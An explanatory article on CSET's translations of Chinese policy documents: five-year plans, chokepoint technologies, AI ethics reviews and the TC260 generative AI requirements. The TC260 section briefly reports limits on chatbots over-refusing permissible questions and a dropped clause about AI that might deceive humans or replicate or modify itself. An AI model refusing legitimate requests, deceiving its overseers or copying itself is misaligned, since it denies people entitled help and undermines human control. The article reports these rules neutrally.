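# Ben Murphy and CSET's Translations of Chinese AI Policy Documents

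## Ben Murphy and How CSET Translates Chinese Documents

Ben Murphy is the translation manager at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organization at Georgetown University in Washington. He edits the English translations of foreign-language policy documents that CSET publishes for free on its website. Most of the originals are Chinese, and they include five-year plans, technical standards, reports from government think tanks, and writings by military officers. Researchers and journalists who cannot read Chinese quote these translations, and CSET was the first to translate some of the texts into English.

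Murphy spent 14 years at the Central Intelligence Agency before he joined CSET. According to his staff page, CSET's *Ben Murphy*, he managed translation there and worked as a linguist, analyst, editor, instructor and project manager. He holds a master's degree in East Asian studies from Harvard and a bachelor's in history from Reed College, and he studied at universities in Taipei and in Fujian province. CSET credited him as "Translation Lead" in 2020 and as "Translation Manager" by March 2023, on the title page of its *Outline of the Plan for the Strategy to Expand Domestic Demand* (2023). He has published little commentary under his own name, so his public record is mostly text he edited and a few CSET reports on Chinese technology policy.

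CSET was founded in 2019 with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. In CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), Helen Toner, the interim executive director, lists foreign-language skill among the foundations of the center's approach. CSET writes about the security side of new technology for American decision-makers, so it favors documents related to chips, AI, industrial policy or the armed forces. The collection is therefore not a representative sample of what the Chinese government writes. It also includes documents from other countries. The staff page lists a set of Russian AI policies, and CSET has translated Israeli rules on screening foreign investment.

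### From the Chinese text to the English page

CSET's translation of the 14th Five-Year Plan, the Chinese government's program for 2021 to 2025, shows the usual format. China's legislature passed the plan in March 2021. The web page for CSET's *Outline of the People's Republic of China 14th Five-Year Plan* (2021) opens with a short introduction, where CSET explains that "outline" is Beijing's label for the longest and most authoritative version of a plan. The page then links to the Chinese text on the government's site and to an archived copy, so readers can still check the English against the text the translators used if the government edits or removes its page. Next, the page gives an exchange rate (6.5 yuan to the dollar on May 12, 2021) for converting any sums in the text. A translator's note then points to CSET's version of the Communist Party proposal from which the government drafted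 the plan.

The title page of that proposal, CSET's *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2020), lists Etcetera Language Group, an outside company, as translator and Murphy as editor. Both names also appear in CSET's *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), the equivalent text for 2026 to 2030. CSET refers to its "in-house translation team", but the first drafts of these two documents came from outside. The credits do not divide the labor further, so a given phrase or footnote could be the agency's work or Murphy's.

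One footnote in the 2026 translation does give his view, in the third person. Xinhua, the state news agency, had released its own English version on the day the Chinese appeared. CSET made another anyway because, "in the opinion of CSET's translation manager", Xinhua's English loses much of the nuance. The CSET version is thick with notes. Where the Chinese text tells Party members to grasp the "Two Establishes" and strengthen the "Four Consciousnesses", footnotes spell out each item on each list. (The Two Establishes turn out to be Xi Jinping's status as the Party's core and the guiding status of his thought.)

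Some outside evidence supports distrusting official English translations. In China Focus' *What's Lost in Translation?*, a researcher describes comparing passages from 91 Chinese speeches and policy documents with their official translations and finding critical differences. The texts were foreign policy statements from 2013 to 2019, so the findings support Murphy's complaint about an economic plan only by analogy.

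CSET also publishes Translation Snapshots, short posts that gather its translations on one theme and summarize each. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025), for instance, covers five documents on Chinese AI standards and gives the Chinese and English release dates of each. A Snapshot ends with a link to a form through which anyone can request a translation, and with Murphy's email address for feedback. The judgments in the posts, such as the doubt that Chinese AI companies will follow the standards closely, are those of CSET as an institution.

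### The glossary, and words that will not hold still

Murphy maintains a Chinese-English technical glossary with support from the Emerging Technology Observatory, CSET's public data project. It had more than 16,000 entries by December 2024, and some entries were edited as late as March 2026. Each entry includes the Chinese term, an English translation, the pronunciation, the date of the last change and, usually, a note.

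The entries in Murphy's *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary* vary in detail. The July 2022 entry for AI对齐 gives only the translation "AI alignment". For 985工程, "the 985 Project", he explains that the 39 universities in this program form China's top tier, above 77 others that belong only to a broader scheme called the 211 Project. He marks "360 Smart Brain", the name of a Chinese AI model, as tentative because the company's website has no English and he had to rely on press usage. He defines a "zero-day vulnerability" as a software flaw that the vendor knows about and has not patched, whereas many security specialists would define it as one the vendor does not yet know about. His entire note on a housing and health project of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is "CAS thing." The glossary is a working file that Murphy shares, and other translators use it too. The Chinese-language division of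 the American Translators Association lists it among its reference works in *Chinese/English Terminology Database and Dictionaries*.

A glossary works well for names but less well for ordinary words such as *anquan* (安全), which can mean "safety" or "security". In a note to the 2026 proposal, CSET defines safety as protection from accidental harm and security as protection from deliberate harm, and leaves the choice to the translator each time. In one passage about China's future energy system, the translator used both "safe" and "secure" for the single Chinese word.

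In AI policy, the choice between "safety" and "security" can mislead. To an English reader, "AI safety" suggests models that behave dangerously, while "AI security" suggests hackers and hostile states. In February 2024 TC260, a Chinese standards committee, issued technical requirements for generative AI services. CSET titled its translation "Basic Safety Requirements", but the committee's own English title uses "security". Someone who saw only CSET's title could take the document for a Chinese counterpart to Western AI safety work, and someone who saw only the official one could assume it was about cybersecurity. Neither title indicates how much of the document concerns political censorship. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions that resemble the American and British AI safety institutes, notes the mismatch between the titles in a footnote and uses "safety/security"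 in its own translations.

CSET has also changed its own translation of *qiangguo* (强国, literally "strong nation"). In 2020 it used "superpower", so China was to become a cultural, talent and even sports superpower. The 2026 translation uses "world power" for the geopolitical sense and "powerhouse" for strength in a single field. According to a note, a world power ranks above a "great power", the usual translation of *daguo* (大国, "big country"). The new terms are probably better, but a reader comparing the two English texts might conclude that Beijing had scaled down its ambitions, even though the Chinese word is the same.

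### Errors and delays

CSET's best-documented mistake concerns a speech by Xi Jinping on supply chains. In the translation it published on November 10, 2020, Xi called for deterrent capabilities "based on artificially cutting off supply to foreigners". Six days later, after readers objected, CSET changed the line to say that China should deter "foreigners who would artificially cut off supply" to it. The Chinese phrase, 对外方人为断供, is word for word something like "toward foreign side artificial supply cutoff", so a translator could easily get the direction wrong. The correction changed China's role from attacking in a trade war to preparing to retaliate. In a footnote, CSET quoted the old wording, called it misleading and credited the "astute readers" who had caught it.

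The old wording continued to circulate. Moon of Alabama's *Lost In Translations* (2021), a post on a blog hostile to American foreign policy, reproduces CSET's footnote and describes how a reader encountered the uncorrected line at a German chamber of commerce seminar about eight months after the correction. The reader wrote to the presenter, whose colleague checked and agreed that the milder reading was right. The blogger also accused a *Wall Street Journal* columnist of being misled by the error. That charge is weaker, since the column described China threatening a cutoff in order "to deter aggression", which is close to the corrected meaning. The official English version on a China Daily site, Xi (2021), is dated January 2021, two months after CSET's.

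Some smaller errors have gone uncorrected for longer. The English title of the 2020 Party proposal gives the end date of its long-range objectives as 2030, but the Chinese title and the English text both have 2035. The wrong year was still on CSET's web page for the document in July 2026, even though a footnote on that page had been changed from "superpower" to "world power". The introduction to the 2026 proposal attributes it to the Fifth Plenum of the Party's Central Committee, but the document itself names the Fourth. Neither error would mislead anyone who reads past the first page, but people copy titles and introductions into citations.

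How long a reader waits for the English varies enormously.

| Document | Chinese release | CSET translation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on critical minerals | December 2024 | December 2024 | Same day |
| Party proposal for the 14th Five-Year Plan | November 3, 2020 | December 1, 2020 | 28 days |
| Generative AI service requirements | February 29, 2024 | April 4, 2024 | 35 days |
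| 14th Five-Year Plan | March 12, 2021 | May 12, 2021 | 61 days |
| Party proposal for the 15th Five-Year Plan | October 28, 2025 | February 13, 2026 | 108 days |
| Draft standard on AI data annotation | April 3, 2024 | October 28, 2025 | 573 days |

Length explains part of this, since a trade notice is short and the English translation of the 14th plan runs to about 140 pages, but urgency presumably explains more. The last row is harder to explain. China finalized the annotation standard in April 2025, six months before CSET published its translation of the draft. In December 2025, CSET reported that it had still not seen a public copy of the final text and complained that the standards body often withholds new standards for months. That explains why CSET translated a draft, but not why it waited, since the draft had been public all along.

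### Other translators, human and otherwise

Several other projects also translate Chinese texts, but take different approaches from CSET. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, writes ChinAI, a newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI with his own commentary. DigiChina, at Stanford, works on Chinese digital policy and convenes specialists to debate it, as in its *Forum* on technology in the 15th Five-Year Plan. The Center for Strategic Translation adds introductory essays and glossaries to its texts for readers who know nothing about Chinese politics.

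Interpret: China is the closest parallel to CSET's translation work. CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, started it in February 2022 with money from the Ford Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation. It pairs documents with signed analysis. In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, for example, Arcesati and Creemers each interpret the same four translated texts, so readers can compare what the two specialists emphasize. Interpret also displays Chinese and English side by side, including for Xi's speech *国家中长期经济社会发展战略若干重大问题*, which CSET made an error in translating. Anyone who knows some Chinese can therefore check a suspicious line in seconds, whereas CSET's readers have to open the source link and search for the sentence.

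Translators were using software on these texts well before chatbots. When the draft of the 14th plan came out in March 2021, a journalist at Pekingnology used DeepL to produce the excerpts in *Select translations of the 14th FYP (2021-2025) and Objectives through 2035*, and told readers they could get a pretty good idea of the whole draft by pasting it into DeepL themselves. Five years later, Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, published a bilingual edition of the whole next plan, *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, which credits the translation and formatting to Claude Cowork, an AI agent from Anthropic. Its Chinese text is evidently the draft put before the legislature, since a preface defers to whatever text the meeting finally adopts. The Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) dates the adoption to March 12, 2026.

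The plan reuses many sentences from the Party proposal that CSET had translated a month earlier, so the two translations can be compared directly. Claude's English is readable and nearly always conveys the gist, but it is less reliable on details. It translates one slogan, 中国式现代化, as "Modernization with Chinese Characteristics" in a heading and "Chinese-style modernization" in the text. In CSET's version, relationships between great powers drive the international situation, while Claude writes that the "transformation" of those relationships affects it, although nothing in the Chinese corresponds to "transformation". A more serious error is in a passage on doctrine, where the Chinese refers to the 20th Party Congress and all the plenums of the 20th Central Committee. Claude translates this as "the 20th and successive Central Committees", although the later committees do not exist yet. The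 opening chapters also have no translator's notes, so the "two establishments" and the "four consciousnesses" are left unexplained.

Formal tests of machine translation fit this picture, though they lag behind the technology. *Automated evaluation of LLMs for effective machine translation of Mandarin Chinese* (2026) compared Google Translate, GPT-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek and found that the language models handled news well and literature unevenly. Party documents fall somewhere between the two, since their grammar is plain but their meaning often depends on a stock phrase. In ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, Ding translated an essay by a working translator who had found that both Google Translate and ChatGPT mistranslated this kind of phrase. An English abstract reported "limited evidence" that bilingual children learn to speak later. Both programs translated this as evidence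 with some limits, but academics use the phrase to mean that there is too little evidence to support the claim. The translator compared machine translation to McDonald's, which did not put other restaurants out of business, and predicted that the best human translators would become a luxury service. Her examples come from 2024, and current models are much stronger.

The Loop's *Lost in translation* takes a harder line, arguing that algorithms flatten the political meaning of Chinese texts. Its example is "common prosperity", a slogan that Western commentators misread as a return to socialist confiscation. But people made that mistake, and as far as anyone knows, a person also reversed the direction of Xi's supply-chain threat. The stronger argument for CSET's method is that a named editor is responsible for the text. Readers who spotted the Xi error had someone to write to, and CSET left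 a dated record of the mistake. An editor could also take responsibility for a machine draft and record corrections to it, which would shorten the long waits in the table above.

Murphy has taken no known public position on machine translation. CSET partly automates the summaries in its Scout tool, which tracks Chinese-language articles on technology, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*. For full translations, the February 2026 title page still credits Etcetera Language Group and Murphy, but it doesn't show whether the agency starts from a machine draft.

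## Five-Year Plans and China's Dependence on Foreign Technology

A five-year plan is the Chinese government's program for the economy and other areas of policy, from chip research to nursery places. The Communist Party's Central Committee first adopts a proposal, a long list of priorities in general terms. CSET noted in its introduction to the 2020 proposal that such documents contain no numerical measures of success, which appear in later plans. The government then drafts the outline, which the legislature passes the following March. After that, ministries write plans for particular sectors, and provinces, cities and counties write their own.

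The last part of the 14th Five-Year Plan, in CSET's translation, explains how the plan is supposed to be carried out. Annual plans split the five-year targets into yearly ones. Major projects listed in the plan get simpler approval, priority for central funds, and guaranteed land. The government evaluates progress halfway through and at the end, and counts the results when it assesses local officials. Even goals that read like slogans can therefore change what mayors and ministries do.

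### What the 14th plan asked for

The 14th plan has few numbers for a document of its length. Its main table lists 20 indicators, of which the government labels eight "binding" and twelve "anticipated". Officials must make sure that China meets the binding ones on schedule. For the anticipated ones, they create favorable conditions and rely mainly on companies. The binding targets cover schooling, energy use, carbon emissions, air, water, forests, and the supply of grain and energy. (CSET's English table puts "less than" signs on the grain and energy figures, which must be a slip, since both are minimums.)

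All three innovation targets are only anticipated, the type of target for which the government accepted the least responsibility. Foreign readers tend to study the technology goals most closely. Spending on research and development (R&D) was to grow by more than 7% a year, high-value patents were to rise from 6.3 to 12 per 10,000 people, and core digital industries were to grow from 7.8% to 10% of GDP. Elsewhere in the text, the government says it will raise basic research to more than 8% of R&D spending.

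The plan lists AI first among seven "cutting-edge" research fields. The government wanted breakthroughs in theory, dedicated AI chips and open-source platforms such as deep learning frameworks, the software that developers use to build AI models. The plan treats language processing as one item alongside images, voice and video, which was a reasonable view in March 2021, before chatbots took off. In a separate list of digital industries, the AI entry covers datasets for key sectors and products such as smart medical equipment and delivery vehicles. For chips, the plan covers design software, manufacturing equipment, high-purity materials, memory, and newer semiconductors such as silicon carbide.

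These lists are good evidence of what Beijing wanted, but the plans are a poor source on what happened. The 14th plan opens by declaring that China had met the objectives of the 13th. The University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC 2022) found that China had missed one, because R&D spending reached 2.4% of GDP against a goal of 2.5%. The shortfall came to about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion), more than the 2020 budgets of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the US National Science Foundation combined. In the 14th plan's table, the government instead set a growth rate for R&D spending and said it would "strive" to beat the share of GDP reached in the previous period, which was probably an easier target to meet.

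Money raised for technology has also fallen short of official targets. The 14th plan calls for better use of guidance funds, which combine public and private money and invest it in industries the state favors. Ngor Luong, Zachary Arnold and Murphy examined these funds in *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (2021), a CSET study that relied on Chinese-language sources. By early 2020, officials had set up more than 1,700 funds with a combined target of about 11 trillion yuan, but the funds had raised less than 5 trillion. Adding up their announced sizes therefore gives more than twice the amount raised. The amount raised was still large, and Luong, Arnold and Murphy thought the model had real advantages over ordinary subsidies.

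### The sector plans

The sector plans that followed the 14th plan contain more detail, and CSET (2025) summarizes several that it has translated in a Translation Snapshot. The big data plan of November 2021 aims to make data easier to obtain and use while improving its security. The standards plan, issued two weeks later, names technologies for which China is writing national standards. It also calls for aligning those standards with international ones so that Chinese companies can compete better abroad.

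The third plan is the September 2022 "Special Plan for the Technology Factor of Production Market". Chinese planners treat technology as a factor of production, like land or labor, and want a working market in it. Most of the plan deals with turning discoveries made in China into products. Planners had reason to worry about this, as the newspaper articles discussed below show. The plan also proposes new ways to exploit foreign technology, including technology transfer and recruiting talent from abroad.

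Older strategies stay in force alongside the new plans. In an earlier Snapshot, CSET (2022) judged that Made in China 2025, an industrial strategy from the previous decade, was still highly influential. A topic missing from the latest plan may therefore be covered by an older document that still applies.

### AI and self-reliance in the 15th plan

Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI on April 25, 2025, between the two plans, and Murphy translated the state media account of it. Xi acknowledged weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies, and called for a concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software. He wanted AI development to be self-reliant and strongly oriented toward applications. He also said AI brings unprecedented risks, and asked for systems to monitor the technology, warn of dangers and respond to emergencies.

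The Party proposal of October 2025 has the same emphasis on chips, software and applications. In CSET's translation, the Party calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in six fields. Integrated circuits come first, followed by industrial machine tools, high-end instruments, system software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The language is more urgent than in the 14th plan, which described fighting "tough battles" for key technologies.

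The change on AI is larger. In 2021 the government treated AI mostly as a research field and a young industry. The 2025 proposal instructs officials to carry out an "AI+" initiative, which means using AI in scientific research, industry, culture, public services and social governance. It also lists embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other physical machines, among the industries that should become new sources of growth. This comparison needs some caution because the 2025 document is a Party proposal and the 2021 document is a government outline. The fairest comparisons are between the 2020 and 2025 proposals, and between the 14th plan and the March 2026 outline.

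CSET does not appear to have translated that 2026 outline. One English version is the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* from EUCLERA, a technical assistance project on Chinese legal reform, and Sinocism has an AI-made version of the draft. Like the previous plan, the draft had 20 main indicators, three of them on innovation, according to LexisNexis China's *China Unveils 20 Major Targets in the Draft Outline*. R&D spending is again to grow by more than 7% a year. Yicai Global's *China Aims to Boost R&D Spending by Over 7% Per Year* reported that Premier Li Qiang told the legislature this matched the previous plan. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) said the new outline puts more weight than its predecessor on combining digital technology with AI.

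### "Chokepoints" and the 35 articles

In September 2020, Xi told a group of scientists that China relied on imports for "some critical devices, components, and raw materials". Chinese plans often describe the same problem, usually with the phrase "controlled by others", but they rarely name the technologies or the foreigners. Murphy found an exception in *Science and Technology Daily*, a newspaper that China's science ministry oversees. He described it in *Chokepoints*, a report CSET published in May 2022.

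Between April 19 and July 3, 2018, the newspaper ran 35 articles, each on one technology that China had to import. The series began the same month the United States cut the telecom company ZTE off from American chips, and the second article was about ZTE. An appendix to Murphy's report, *Key Details of the 35 "Chokepoint" Technologies*, has a row for each article that lists the foreign suppliers, any Chinese competitors, the experts quoted, China's difficulties and its efforts to catch up. It attributes each claim to the expert who made it, or to the newspaper where the reporter seems to be speaking. It puts CSET's own observations in square brackets and links to archived copies of the newspaper pages.

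This method makes the report easy to check, though one row contains a mistake. The cell on China's difficulties with LiDAR, the laser sensors used in self-driving cars, repeats a passage about touch sensors for robots. CSET's *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies* (2021), a translation of the Chinese education ministry's summary of the series, fills part of the gap. ("Stranglehold" and "chokepoint" both translate the Chinese word 卡脖子.) Together, the two documents give a concrete picture of China's position in 2018.

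| Technology | Leading foreign suppliers | The gap in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Photolithography machines, which print circuits on chips | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon and Canon (Japan) | China's best machine worked at 90 nanometers, foreign ones at a dozen or so |
| Microchips | Intel (US), Arm (UK) | 28 nanometers in China, 10 abroad |
| LiDAR | Velodyne (US) | Velodyne had over 80% of the market |
| Ceramic capacitors | Murata, TDK and Kyocera (Japan) | 300 layers in China, 1,000 in Japan |
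| High-pressure piston pumps | Firms in the US, Germany and Japan | Under 2,000 hours without failure in China, over 8,000 abroad |

Murphy finds that Chinese companies themselves create much of China's dependence on foreign technology. Both private and state-owned firms often put their brands and profits ahead of Beijing's industrial policy, and they buy foreign parts because they don't trust domestic ones.

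Chinese companies usually have sensible reasons for buying foreign products. The main bearing makes up about 5% of the cost of a tunnel boring machine, but if it fails underground, repairing it on the spot is extremely difficult or impossible. Chinese manufacturers of these machines therefore spent nearly $150 million a year on well-known foreign bearings. An engineer at a Chinese maker of underwater connectors recalled an oil company saying that Chinese firms "wouldn't dare to use" domestic ones, because a single failure would cost so much. Some robotics companies preferred secondhand imported robots to new Chinese ones. Phone makers wanted capacitors that were identical from batch to batch, and Japanese suppliers were better at that.

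These choices are reasonable for each company, but they keep the domestic product bad. Chinese developers of chip design software had fewer users than their American competitors, so they got less feedback and improved more slowly. Li Guojie, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, asked how domestic chips could keep improving if nobody used them. Xia Gang, chief engineer at the China Information Security Research Institute, worried that a short foreign ban on chip design software would not help Chinese developers, because users would look for pirated copies and wait for the ban to end. Foreign suppliers could make things worse by cutting prices. More than 20 Chinese makers of indium tin oxide targets, a material for coating display screens, suffered huge losses after prices fell 90% from their peak.

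Murphy also found that breakthroughs at Chinese universities and research institutes often fail to reach the market. The clearest case is aviation design software, which Chinese and foreign developers both started working on in the 1980s. Foreign firms kept upgrading their programs and making them easier to use, while in China only the unit that wrote a program could understand it, and nobody improved the interface. Yao Weixing, a professor in Nanjing who develops such software, partly blamed the way universities judge their staff. He wanted researchers to be able to get good annual reviews while working on programs that take several years to finish.

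Other technologies stalled at different points. Universities did most of the research on fuel cells while companies waited to see what would happen. The prototype of a Chinese underwater connector was damaged in trials, and the connector never went into mass production. China was at the forefront of electron microscopes in the 1960s and 1970s, but by 2018 no Chinese company made transmission electron microscopes. The 2022 technology market plan was meant to solve this problem. The 2025 Party proposal also addresses it, calling for testing platforms between the laboratory and the factory and for more government purchases of domestic inventions.

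The articles are franker than the plans, but the people quoted in them had interests too. Many ran companies or laboratories in the field they described, and several asked for subsidies, government purchases or protection, which gave them a reason to exaggerate the foreign lead. The optimistic claims need the same care. To show that Chinese processors were catching up, one expert said that by 2014 they matched Intel's Pentium 4, a chip that was already about a decade old. Murphy summarized and organized what the newspaper printed but did not test the engineering claims. The finding that Chinese customers distrust Chinese goods is the most believable, since a state newspaper gains little by reporting it.

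### How the list was received, and what changed

The list in *Chokepoints* was already public. A national newspaper had printed it, mostly on the front page, and CSET had published the education ministry's summary in English a year before Murphy's report, though English speakers had paid it little attention. The Register, a British technology news site, still called it a "semi-secret list" in its headline about *Chokepoints*. The Wire China, a business magazine, was more careful, calling the articles unusually candid but slightly dated.

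Defense One's *China's chip chokepoints* (2024) revisited the technologies behind advanced chips on the 2018 list. China still depended on American design software for the most advanced work and on Japanese companies for the best photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used in printing circuits. It also seemed to have no company that could make the most precise polishing equipment. China had narrowed the gap in the chips themselves. Its best in 2018 was 28 nanometers, and a recent Huawei phone had a 7-nanometer chip, though the leading edge elsewhere had moved to 2 or 3. But the manufacturer had probably made that chip on a machine bought from the Dutch company ASML before export controls took effect.

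The Chinese firms Hesai and RoboSense have become leading suppliers of LiDAR for cars, while the American company Velodyne merged with another American company, Ouster, in 2023. Huang Wuling, one of the experts in the 2018 series, had predicted that a newer type of LiDAR without rotating parts would let Chinese companies start level with foreign ones. Chinese phone makers depended on Google's Android in 2018, but in 2024 Huawei released an operating system that no longer runs Android apps. Some of the 35 technologies may therefore no longer be weaknesses for China, and each one needs checking before it is cited as a current weakness.

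### Is China still catching up?

In August 2025, Murphy said that the newer plans contain little about acquiring foreign technology because China is "not playing catch-up so much anymore".

Some of the documents support him. CSET's summaries of the two newest plans in its August 2025 Snapshot, on education and agriculture, both mention self-sufficiency but not acquiring technology abroad. In the 2025 proposal, the Party wants China to match or lead other countries in more fields. China also has technology of its own to protect. In August 2025, CSET also published the *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), which Murphy co-translated and edited. In June 2026, The Star's *China team drafts 'comprehensive' sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026) reported that Chinese researchers had proposed export limits on 63 technologies. Trivium China's *China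 is rethinking its industrial technology export controls* warns against treating that research as a list of future controls, but sees it as a sign that Beijing may copy the American approach.

Other evidence weighs against Murphy's remark. The technology market plan, which proposed technology transfer and foreign recruitment, ran through 2025, so it was still in effect when he spoke. The 14th plan itself called for more imports of advanced technology and for foreign-funded companies to take part in national research projects. Two months after his remark, the Party proposed an immigration system for high-tech talent and "extraordinary measures" for chips, which a government that felt it had caught up in chips would not need. The remark fits chipmaking equipment poorly, though it fits LiDAR well. The 2022 plan does not refute it, because Murphy was speaking of newer plans and qualified his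 claim with "so much".

Murphy's explanation for the silence is also only one of several. American export controls have made some technology much harder to buy, which gives planners less reason to write about buying it. Chinese officials also know that foreigners read their plans, and may leave things out for that reason. One small example may be the article on stainless steel for rocket engines in Murphy's appendix. It is the only one of the 35 that names no foreign supplier or country, and CSET's note suggests that the newspaper may not have wanted to reveal whom China was copying.

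## AI Ethics Rules, White Papers and Generative AI Standards

CSET's translations on AI governance range from ministry regulations to an interview with a scientist. Their legal force differs greatly, though they look much alike in English. China has no general AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains that the government relies on broader legislation, rules for particular technologies, and technical standards.

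"Measures" (办法) issued by ministries are binding. The most important for chatbots are the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, which seven government bodies issued together, according to Digital Watch's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. National standards rank lower. Most AI standards have numbers that begin with GB/T, where the T means "recommended", so a company does not break the law just by ignoring one. But regulators can use a standard to judge the safety reports that companies file, which gives companies a strong reason to follow it.

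Technical documents from the standards committee TC260 have even lower formal status, but the one from February 2024 had considerable force in practice because TC260 told companies to test their services against it and submit the results when they filed. Ethics norms set out duties without penalties. White papers and the opinions of individual experts are not binding, even when their titles suggest otherwise. For example, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), which CSET translated, is a proposal by law professors that a university institute posted on its WeChat account.

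### Ethics norms and ethics reviews

A state committee on AI governance published the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence in September 2021. The norms, which CSET translated as *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), apply to anyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI. They set out six basic duties: advancing human welfare, promoting fairness, protecting privacy and security, keeping AI controllable and trustworthy, strengthening accountability, and improving education in ethics.

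The duty on control is the most concrete. People must be free to refuse an AI service, stop interacting with it at any time and shut the system down, and AI must always remain under human control. Humans bear ultimate responsibility for what AI does. Under the duty on education, people should neither underestimate nor exaggerate the ethical risks. CSET notes in its introduction that the document has no enforcement mechanism or punishments.

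The newer measures on AI ethics reviews add committees and deadlines to similar principles. They build on 2023 rules for all of science, which CSET has also translated. Eleven government bodies and state scientific organizations published a draft in August 2025, and CSET translated it as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026).

The draft requires a review of any project involving AI research or development in mainland China that may pose ethical risks to health, human dignity, the environment, public order or sustainable development. The project's leader applies to the organization's own ethics committee, which must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. An organization without a suitable committee uses an outside "service center" set up by local or national authorities. The application covers the algorithms,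 data, funding and expected users, and includes a risk assessment.

At least five committee members attend the review meeting, though two can review a low-risk project. The committee has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse. After approval, it generally checks the project again at least once a year and can suspend it.

Some projects also need a second review by experts whom the government convenes:

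- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behavior, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilize public opinion
- highly autonomous decision-making systems that could put safety or health at risk

Under an exception in the draft, a project may not need the expert review if regulators already require a filing or approval for that type of AI and check ethics as part of it. Public chatbots already go through a filing process, so many of them might avoid the expert review even though they can clearly influence opinion.

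The measures are now final, although still labeled "trial". Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026) dates their adoption to March 20, 2026, and the industry ministry announced them on April 3. CSET published its English translation of the draft on May 12, more than a month after the final version came out, and said it was translating the final version too. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) includes an unofficial English translation of the final text, which shows that the measures took effect as soon as the government issued them.

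The list of projects that need expert review is nearly the same as in the draft. Privacy is now a separate topic in every review, and a service center cannot carry out both reviews of the same project. The article on penalties now names China's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws. The draft required applicants to assess risks from the "misuse" and "abuse" of their technology, but the final version is looser and mentions only its expected application. The two English texts have different translators, so small differences in wording prove little, but a translator is unlikely to have dropped both words by accident.

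Some English descriptions of the measures are misleading. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls them a "guideline", which sounds voluntary. CSET's introduction uses stronger language than the draft. It says the reviews confirm that technology does not "undermine the Communist Party-led social order", while the draft refers only to "public order". The wording is CSET's and not the Chinese ministries', though it is a reasonable reading given the category on public opinion.

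### What the February 2024 requirements ask of companies

TC260 wrote its Basic Safety Requirements to support the 2023 interim measures. The drafters included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Zhipu AI, as well as a research institute of the police ministry, so companies helped write the rules that they would have to follow. An appendix to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists 31 risks in five groups:

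- eight violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as copyright infringement and leaking trade secrets
- seven violations of people's rights, such as defamation and invasion of privacy
- two failures of quality, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, which matter most in services such as medicine or critical infrastructure

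Before collecting training data, a company must assess each source, and it cannot collect from any source where more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". After collecting the data, it checks it again against the same limit. It must then filter everything that remains, keep records of where the data came from, and get people's consent to use their personal information. It also cannot use data if it finds copyright infringement in it.

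The company then tests a sample of the filtered data. Human reviewers look at no fewer than 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be free of all 31 risks. Software checks at least 10% of the data, with a pass mark of 98%. (CSET's English has "4,000 corpora", which sounds like 4,000 whole datasets. Its translation of a later draft has "pieces of data", which is clearer.)

To test the model's answers, the company writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and updates them every month. It picks at least 1,000 of them at random and checks the model's answers by hand, with a list of keywords, and with a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories). At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable under each method.

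There are separate tests for refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of 300 or more questions that it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5% of a set of 300 or more that it should answer. The second set has to include some questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A company therefore cannot pass by making its chatbot decline every question about Chinese politics, because the chatbot has to answer most of them in a way that regulators will accept.

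These rules are specific, but they give companies a lot of leeway. A model can pass even if one in ten of its sampled answers contains a listed risk. A company can also write the questions, run the tests and grade the answers itself, as long as three responsible managers sign the report. Its score therefore depends partly on how hard it makes the questions.

### How the rules changed, and a clause that disappeared

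One passage in the February 2024 document resembles Western work on severe AI risks. It tells companies to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be careful with AI that may be able to deceive humans or to replicate or modify itself. It also tells them to focus on the possible use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

TC260 added the passage after the first draft of October 2023, which is translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The passage is not in the draft national standard of May 2024, which the committee based on the February document and which is translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). It is also not in the requirements of the final national standard, issued in April 2025 and translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements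 for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

| | October 2023 draft | February 2024 document | May 2024 draft standard | April 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage on long-term risks | No | Yes | No | No |
| 90% pass mark for answers | Required | Required | In a reference appendix | Required |
| Third-party base models must be registered with regulators | Yes | Yes | No | No |
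| Check on the supply of chips and software | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Regular inspections for backdoors | No | No | No | Yes |

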